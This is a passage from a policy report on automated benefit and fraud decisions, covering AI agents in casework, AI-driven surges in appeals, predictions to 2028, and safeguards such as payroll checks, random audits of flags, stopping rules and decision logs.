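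Carer's Allowance is an even better example, because its staff did useful work when they got to a case, but they left 57,400 cases unopened in 2022–23. If an agent could have given each one a first reading for a hypothetical £2, the total cost would have been about £115,000. Carers like Ruth Hale could have had an early warning.

An agent can also look for reasons not to act. It could probably have run the payroll check that HMRC left out of its Child Benefit exercise. With access to the right papers, it could have found the proof of citizenship that some flagged voters in Travis County, Texas, had already given. In Elena's case, telling the agent to look for evidence that Marco had left might have been enough, because it would then have had a reason to open the lease.

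Some agencies are already using AI for this kind of work. Services Australia has tried using machine learning to find cases in its backlog of possible debts that are likely to end with no debt, so that it can remove them. Earlier audits had put such cases at about 7% of debt determinations, according to iTnews' *Services Australia describes fraud, debt-related machine learning use cases*. iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs tests using AI to tackle 82,645 unprocessed claims* describes a tool that Australia's veterans' department has built to extract medical details from the long files behind its claims. A caseworker who has those details has more time for the parts of a claim that need judgment.

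Agents could find people who are owed money as well. Eligible Americans miss out on more than $140 billion of federal benefits a year, partly because the paperwork is too hard. Ramos (2026), in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, complains that a large share of government AI looks for fraud and rule-breaking instead. The same technology could do both, but agencies have mostly chosen to use it for enforcement.

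Agents also make second reviews easy to run, but these are less useful than they seem if both reviewers are the same model. Suppose an agent gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong, and a second agent catches 80% of the errors it can detect. If it can detect all of them, 100 remain. If half the errors come from both agents misreading something in the same way, such as an old note, the second agent misses all 250 of those and 50 of the others, so 300 remain. That is still a useful improvement on 500, provided the second agent does not change many correct decisions to wrong ones.

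The argument is strongest where an agent could find the missing fact in a file or with a phone call, and much weaker where the rule itself is the problem. An agent could not have helped Noor Visser, because her debt came from the Dutch all-or-nothing rule and not from a mistake about her payments. Nor would an agent that read records better have stopped Robodebt's managers from ignoring legal advice. Some agents could point out that a rule conflicts with the statute, but lawyers had already done that about Robodebt in 2014.

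### When claimants have agents too

People can use AI to answer the letter, and many already do. Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries for government services where demand had surged and an official or other credible source attributed the surge to AI. They found 84 cases, including nine in benefits and social protection. The caseload of some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, rose by 55% in 2025, and the courts attributed most of the increase to AI-generated claims.

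In 87% of the cases, people used language models to write legally sophisticated text cheaply and handled the rest of the process themselves. The text is often long as well as plentiful; some submissions to German courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. The researchers saw no sign yet of agents that navigate government websites on people's behalf. That may change soon. As early as 2027, Britain plans to try agents that fill in forms and complete applications for people, according to the UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*.

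This evidence is suggestive but doesn't measure AI's effect. Schmitz and colleagues included only surges that people had already blamed on AI, and in some services the numbers had begun to rise before ChatGPT came out in 2022. The researchers probably also missed cases, because officials can recognise a machine-written letter more easily than a form that an AI agent has filled in.

More appeals could benefit claimants. Most of the people MiDAS accused never appealed, and Michigan later reversed most of the findings against them. An AI assistant that read people's notices, identified the accusation and filed an appeal within 30 days might have exposed the problem years earlier. In the German cases, there is no evidence that AI has improved claimants' chances of winning, but if people file 50% more claims and win as often as before, 50% more people get what they are due.

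Courts can't expand at the same speed. Suppose a court receives and decides 10,000 cases a year. If cases rise by 55% and it decides no more than before, the backlog after a year is 5,500 cases, more than six months' work. Someone like Elena, whose food assistance has stopped, would have to wait behind them.

Governments had responded in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. In 21 cases they introduced their own AI tools, in 14 they made submissions harder, and in 13 they redesigned part of the service. Fees and limits are the quickest option, and the researchers expect them to work in most cases. But they deter poorer people and those who struggle with computers more than they deter companies that file claims for profit. A fee on appeals would be an especially bad response to a rise in false flags.

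Some people use these tools to fabricate evidence or to challenge other people's records. Brazilian officials have dealt with AI-generated medical certificates in disability claims, and some campaigners in the United States have submitted bulk challenges to other people's voter registrations. An agency that relies on documents to clear people will have to work out which documents are real. If its fraud detector is too sensitive, an honest claimant who responds to a flag with a letter written by a chatbot could be flagged again because of the letter.

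### Six predictions

AI agents can do things that no earlier system could, so past cases are an imperfect guide to them. Those cases still support some predictions through the end of 2028, though the percentages are based on judgment rather than calculation.

1. Reviewers who work mainly from an agent's summary will miss many errors that a document elsewhere in the file would have exposed. HMRC's staff approved Child Benefit suspensions for thousands of eligible families because the travel match did not include the evidence that would clear them. Confidence is high, about 85%. A trial would refute this if it gave one group of reviewers the summary and another the whole file, and both caught about the same share of known errors.

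2. Agencies will spend most of the time they save on handling more cases, including old ones, and not on longer reviews. Robodebt's designers used automation to pursue far more people, and Michigan used MiDAS to reopen old claims. The new US immigration vetting centre is an early sign of the same thing. Confidence is about 80%. It would be wrong if agencies with agents published the time staff spend on each adverse decision and most of the figures had held steady or risen.

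3. Agents will gain access to more databases after launch, often without a fresh test of whether the new data suit the purpose. That happened when SAVE took in Social Security records and when HMRC's travel data grew from one year to five. At about 70%, this is less certain, because privacy law and lawsuits may slow it down. The prediction fails if most agents have the same access in 2028 as at launch, or if agencies have published an accuracy test for each addition.

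4. Outsiders will take longer to explain a wave of wrong decisions by an agent than welfare groups took to explain Robodebt. Telangana is the closer comparison, since Amnesty International never managed to audit the linking software. Confidence is only about 60%, because an agent may turn out to make one simple mistake over and over again. If journalists or charities correctly identify the cause of the first such failures within six months, the prediction is wrong.

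5. An agent that has to search for contrary evidence before it flags anyone will produce fewer false flags than a fixed match on the same data. HMRC's restored payroll check cleared more than a fifth of the families it had suspended, and it was a much cruder search than an agent could do. Confidence is about 75%. A side-by-side trial on a random sample, with people checking the true answer from documents, could refute it.

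6. Claims and appeals will keep rising in services that accept long written submissions, and several governments will add fees or limits before they add enough staff. The German courts are the precedent for the rise. For the response, Australia has already considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests after a wave of AI-generated ones. Confidence is about 85% for the rise and 65% for the response. Flat volumes in the affected services would refute the first part, and shorter waiting times without new barriers would refute the second.

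## Which safeguards reduce wrongful decisions?

The payroll check used by HMRC, the British tax authority, is the best-measured safeguard in government data matching. HMRC used it in a pilot, dropped it, and brought it back after thousands of eligible families had lost their Child Benefit. Auditors counted the results at each stage. The evidence for most other safeguards is weaker. For some, it comes from a single field study or from what went wrong without them, and a few have only been proposed.

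The table ranks ten safeguards by the strength of their evidence. Some near the bottom may still be worth adopting because they are cheap and address known failures.

| Safeguard | Step it protects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation from a source outside the match | Inference | HMRC's results with and without a payroll check |
| Random audits with published precision | All five, by revealing errors | Britain and Australia audit payments this way, but seldom flags |
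| Reviewers with documents, time and authority | Determination | Allegheny field study; fewer reversals where Michigan's staff took part |
| Correction of all like cases | Adverse action, afterwards | Large correction exercises, mostly years late |
| Flags that only open an inquiry | Determination and adverse action | HMRC stopped suspending payments first in 2026; too early for results |
| No adverse action on silence alone | Determination and adverse action | Failures without it in Michigan and Australia |
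| Disclosure of the evidence | Inference | Court cases, from a skewed sample |
| Logs of every search and inference | Linkage, comparison and inference | Proposed for matching; established in computer security |
| An error rate at which the programme stops | All five | Untested in benefits work |
| Planted errors | Determination | Untested in benefits work |

### Confirmation from outside the match

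The National Audit Office published enough detail to calculate how much the payroll check improved HMRC's targeting. The last two columns compare the results of opening an enquiry on every match with the results of first removing people whose payroll records show they are still working in Britain.

| Stage | Matches | Ineligible | Precision without the check | Precision with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
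| Pilot, 2024 | 4,183 | 2,245 | 54% | 61% |
| First rollout, 2025 | 23,794 | 9,010 | 38% | 49% |

These figures assume the check cleared only eligible people. HMRC says the simpler version it used in 2025 was less robust and favoured the claimant, so that version probably cleared some ineligible people.

Checking payroll records as one extra source is not enough to prevent wrongful decisions. The check cleared 38% of the families that HMRC eventually treated as eligible, partly because payroll records do not cover the self-employed. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry* describes a mother who was in hospital with sepsis when the travel data recorded her as taking a flight. If she had no job, payroll records could not have helped her, but a letter from the hospital could have.

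The second source must also rest on separate evidence. In the invented case of Elena Duarte, a caseworker's note and a driving licence both indicated that her brother lived in her home, but both dated from the same stay in 2024. Confirmation becomes a formality when an official checks only whether a record is accurate, as Joan Petrie's wage record was.

Once the trouble became obvious in mid-October, HMRC trained its temporary staff to do a simpler version of the check and finished applying it to the open cases within about a month. It could probably have done the same in August.

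### Payroll data for each pay period

Employers in Britain and Australia now report wages to the tax office each time they pay them. These reports let an agency see that Leo Marsh earned $2,000 a fortnight until he lost his job and nothing afterwards. Australia announced its new payroll-matching programme only months after agreeing to repay the Robodebt money, according to iTnews' *Services Australia prepares to match payroll data to prevent overpayments*. Services Australia has released instructions that now tell staff they cannot lawfully raise an employment income debt solely from averaged annual tax data.

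Services Australia also uses the data more carefully. According to its *Single Touch Payroll (STP) troubleshooting*, the agency does not fill in a claimant's report if the payroll record is incomplete or inconsistent. Claimants can reject an employer they do not recognise. If they reject the same employer twice online, trained staff investigate.

YourLifeChoices' *Audit office calls out accuracy and timeliness of Centrelink payments* reports that the agency gives pre-filled wages much of the credit for raising payment accuracy from 93.26% in 2020–21 to 94.03% two years later. But ANAO, the national auditor, found that by June 2023 officials still had no clear evidence that payroll data had improved accuracy. Meanwhile, the monthly rate at which people lost their payments for failing to report earnings had risen from 0.28% to 0.46%. The pandemic makes those years hard to compare, but some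 people may have seen their wages already on the form and assumed they had nothing left to do.

British officials claim large savings from real-time payroll reporting. UKAuthority's *Review identifies strong return on investment from systems for real time filing* cites a £672 million reduction in tax credit overpayments, and HMRC's *Real Time Information programme post implementation review report* adds £491 million from correcting other benefits. Neither figure measures how many people were wrongly accused. Payroll data can also cause new errors. A document published by UK Parliament warns that if an employer's report reaches the benefits system late, the award will be wrong, and a claimant who does not mention the missing wages risks being accused of fraud.

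Pay-period data almost certainly prevent the mistake behind Leo's debt, because nobody has to average anything. But neither country seems to have published a count of false debts before and after the change.

### How to audit flags

Suppose an agency draws 400 of its flags at random and investigates each one thoroughly, and 80 turn out to be wrong.

- Precision: 320 ÷ 400 = 80%
- Standard error: √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points
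- Margin at 95% confidence: 1.96 × 2 = about 4 points

The true precision is therefore probably between 76% and 84%. If the agency raised 20,000 flags that year, probably between 3,200 and 4,800 were wrong. The total number of flags hardly affects the margin of error, but halving that margin would require reviewing four times as many cases, or 1,600.

The agency should also sample people it did not flag, or it will not know how much fraud it misses. A small sample is less informative here. If investigators find no ineligible people among 400 unflagged people, the true rate could still be about 0.75%, or 7,500 people in a million.

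Audits on this scale are practical. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a specialist team check a random sample of benefit claims every year. The benefits it measured for 2025–26 made up 91% of its benefit spending, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026). But these audits measure payments, so they miss families whose benefits the department has wrongly stopped. An agency would need to sample its flags, debts and stopped claims separately.

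HMRC could have checked a random sample of its child benefit suspensions in 2025. When the suspensions became news, a government spokesperson said ministers were "confident that the majority of suspensions are accurate" (BBC News' *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments*). A sample of 400 would probably have put the share that were accurate within about five points of the eventual 38%, well below half, though the result would have depended on the standard of proof.

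An audit achieves little if the auditors check only the agency's own files. Before 2021–22, DWP checked State Pension claims this way, without contacting pensioners. When it began contacting them, it found new types of error, according to its *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026).

Agencies can also publish measures that overstate their accuracy. For 2021–22, Services Australia reported "payment correctness" of 98.9%, which left out most incorrect payments, while ANAO estimated that 81.4% of welfare recipients received the right amount. ANAO could also reproduce only a third of the accuracy results reported over four years, because of calculation errors and undocumented changes of method. Agencies should publish their methods along with their results and let outsiders repeat the calculations.

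### When to stop a programme

Even a good audit may change nothing unless somebody has to act on the result. A stopping rule commits the agency in advance, for example to open no new cases if more than 25% of its flags are wrong. The agency also has to decide whether claimants or the programme should bear the risk that the audit's estimate is too low. If 80 of 400 audited flags are wrong, the true error rate is probably no higher than 24%, so the programme continues. If 95 are wrong, the estimate is still within the limit, but the true rate could be 28%. A rule meant to protect claimants would then stop the programme, because the agency could not show that the true rate was within the limit.

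Such a rule could have spared roughly 13,000 eligible families a suspension if it had made HMRC pause in mid-September to check its first 2,000 or so enquiries. This estimate, based on HMRC's weekly figures, assumes that the later cases were typical of the whole. HMRC opened those first enquiries over seven weeks, but by late October it was opening more than 5,000 a week. When it did stop, it put off more than 14,000 matches that it had not yet started.

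British law already required a pilot before HMRC could use the travel data routinely. A cross-government board approved the wider rollout based on that pilot, but HMRC did not tell the board about its planned changes because it considered them an internal matter. The board now asks agencies once a year whether anything has changed. HMRC decided to drop the check in May 2025 and was in trouble by October, so an annual question might well have come too late.

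Expanding an automated system gradually does not help if its decision rule is bad. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended evaluating Robodebt and expanding it in steps, and the agency accepted all his recommendations, according to the Ombudsman's *Services Australia's Income Compliance Report*. The agency kept averaging people's incomes for two more years.

A stopping rule is also easy to weaken. The agency could set the limit after seeing the results, or measure errors by counting complaints, which did not rise during HMRC's failure. An auditor outside the programme should measure the error rate, and someone who is not responsible for the savings target should have to approve any restart.

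### Suspensions and silence

In HMRC's pilot, 61% of the enquiries found an ineligible claimant, which HMRC thought justified suspending payments at once. But that also means 39% of the suspensions fell on eligible families. Since March 2026, HMRC has investigated before suspending payments, so a match now only opens an enquiry. Agencies can undermine this safeguard by treating a suspension as part of the enquiry, because the family still loses its money.

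A stronger safeguard would bar the agency from acting against someone only because they didn't reply. Even if Joan never replied, the agency would have to find evidence against her by telephoning her, trying another address, or asking her employer. HMRC's new process, which still ends the benefit after two unanswered letters, adds little protection if both go to the same old address.

When an agency cannot find the person receiving a payment, it should not have to keep paying indefinitely. A fair compromise would be to suspend the payment, restore it in full if the person gets in touch, and make no finding of debt or fraud in the meantime.

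### What reviewers and claimants need

Benefits caseworkers need the source documents, enough time to read them, and the power to clear someone without a manager's approval if they are to be as well placed to spot errors as Allegheny's hotline workers. Providing these is expensive for the agency, though investigating a Carer's Allowance case cost only about £43. If caseworkers can open the documents but have daily targets that leave no time to read them, their review becomes a formality.

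An agency could test its reviewers by mixing invented cases with known errors into their work. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If reviewers correct 60 of 100 planted errors, the agency can estimate that they catch 60% of errors of that kind, give or take ten percentage points. The method tests only the kinds of errors the agency thinks to plant, and it overstates how many errors reviewers catch if the invented cases are easy to spot. The agency must also remove every invented case before it affects a real account.

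Claimants need the evidence as well. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, analysed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, people who obtained some evidence about the system won or settled 93%, compared with 9% (one of 11 cases) for people who obtained none. Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. The coding may also exaggerate the gap, because Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and those people probably had better cases to begin with.

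Stewart proposes a right to test the system with changed inputs. Joan could enter her $2,400 under February and see whether the debt disappeared, without seeing the program's code. This right would work well for fixed rules, but it would do less for a claimant like Noor Visser, whose debt followed correctly from a harsh rule.

### Logs and the correction of like cases

When a tribunal finds an error in one person's debt, the agency should look for everyone else with the same error. This is straightforward when the error comes from a fixed rule, such as averaging income, because a program can find every debt calculated that way. Even so, agencies often leave part of the work to the people affected. Some British parents receive too little State Pension because officials failed to record years spent raising children. To correct this, DWP and HMRC invite people who may be affected to apply. Many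 people never apply, as happened in Telangana, so an agency should recalculate awards itself wherever its records allow.

An agency that uses an AI agent needs a log of the agent's work before it can find similar cases. A useful log of Elena's case would list each search the agent ran, each document it opened, each inference it drew, and the documents it left unopened, including her lease. If a tribunal cleared her, the agency could search its logs for every other decision that relied on an old licence address.

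Logs can easily go unread. An agent that handles 10,000 cases a day, with 12 logged steps each, adds 120,000 entries daily, so auditors would have to sample them. The log is also one more sensitive record about people like Elena's brother, who never claimed anything.

### Proposals to modernise the US Privacy Act

The Privacy Act covers only files from which an agency actually retrieves records by name or identifying number, so it leaves out searches by other traits. In the 1970s, for example, the Veterans Administration searched by psychiatric diagnosis and age, then gave another agency the resulting lists of names. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government*, a reform plan from a House Democrat, points out that plain-language questions to an AI system may fall outside the law in the same way.

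Her office would have Congress do the following:

- Regulate each purpose for which an agency uses personal data, with stricter rules for riskier purposes and lighter ones for routine work.
- Extend the definition of matching to cover correlation and inference.
- Abolish the "routine use" exception, and end the president's power to create new purposes by executive order.
- Allow courts to order an agency to stop a violation under the Act itself.
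- Have agencies send logs of high-risk data use automatically to a watchdog that answers to Congress.
- Replace the Data Integrity Boards, which the plan says "lack demonstrable value", with chief privacy officers.

The wider definition of matching would matter most for AI agents, because it could cover every step from a caseworker's note to a stranger's wages. Regulating by purpose is less convincing as a way to prevent errors. HMRC's pilot and its first rollout had the same purpose, but the rollout was much less accurate, so Congress would also have to require accuracy tests. The proposal on logs has a precedent, since the White House budget office told agencies in 2021 which logs to keep for investigating cyberattacks.

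*The Trump Administration Is Using Americans' Sensitive Data*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, proposes two more safeguards. First, before any serious harm, agencies would have to tell people which records they were using, where the records came from, whether a computer was involved and how to correct mistakes. Second, people whom a false record had cut off from public life could go quickly to a federal court, which the think tank calls the "right to reappear". Its main example is the Social Security Administration's decision in April 2025 to add more than 6,000 living immigrants to its file of deaths, which can stop a person from working or using a bank. A fast court route suits an emergency like that, but few people would hire a lawyer over a debt the size of Joan's.

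Trahan's office hopes to start a discussion that will continue in the Congress that opens in January 2027, so these remain proposals.

### Which measures carry over to AI agents

Several safeguards work the same way whether a fixed rule or an AI agent produced the flag. In either case, an agency can refuse to treat a person's failure to reply as grounds for action, require an outside source, or give the reviewer the whole file. An agent could also reduce the work some of these safeguards require, for example by collecting payslips or drafting planted test cases.

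Pilots, stopping rules and published precision depend on the system staying the same after the test. An agent can change whenever the supplier updates the model or the agency connects another database. If an audit takes two months and the model changes every month, the published precision always describes a version no longer in use. The agency would have to keep each version fixed long enough to test it, and run a new pilot before connecting more data.

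Testing with changed inputs also gets harder, because an agent may answer differently each time. Elena could ask for 20 runs with her brother's licence removed from the file. If the agent still counted him as living with her in 18 of them, the licence was not the main reason, even if her letter gave it as the reason.

### Cost, delay and missed fraud

Some programmes can easily afford safeguards. HMRC expected to spend £28 million to save £389 million through the travel data and some smaller Child Benefit checks. The Treasury usually expects savings of at least £3 for every pound spent, so HMRC could have spent about £130 million and still met that test. Even if the savings had been half as large, it could have more than doubled its spending and still passed. Other programmes have less room, and careful checking would make some of them unprofitable. An agency should drop those programmes,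 because they save money only if it skips the checks that would identify innocent people.

Agencies do not always know whether their current methods are worth the money. ANAO found that Services Australia did not measure how effective its debt recovery was.

Delaying suspension would have cost HMRC little compared with the £60 million it estimates the first rollout saved. If it had paid each of the 9,010 ineligible claimants for four more weeks while it waited for an answer, the extra payments would have come to about £975,000 at the 2026–27 rate of £27.05 a week for one child, or £1.6 million if every family had two children. Delay would cost more with a larger benefit, or with an organised gang that could empty its accounts in a week. A short suspension may be reasonable where there is specific evidence of such a risk.

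The most serious objection to these checks is that they miss fraud. DWP overpaid £9.9 billion in 2025–26, or 3.2% of its benefit spending, and it attributes more than two-thirds of the overpayment to fraud. Any check that clears innocent people will also clear some guilty ones. If 5% of the 5,327 claimants whom HMRC's payroll check cleared were ineligible, the check missed 266 people. Paying each of them for one child for another year would cost about £374,000, while the check spared some 5,000 eligible families from proving where they lived. An agency that thinks the true share is higher can find out by auditing a random sample of the people it has cleared.
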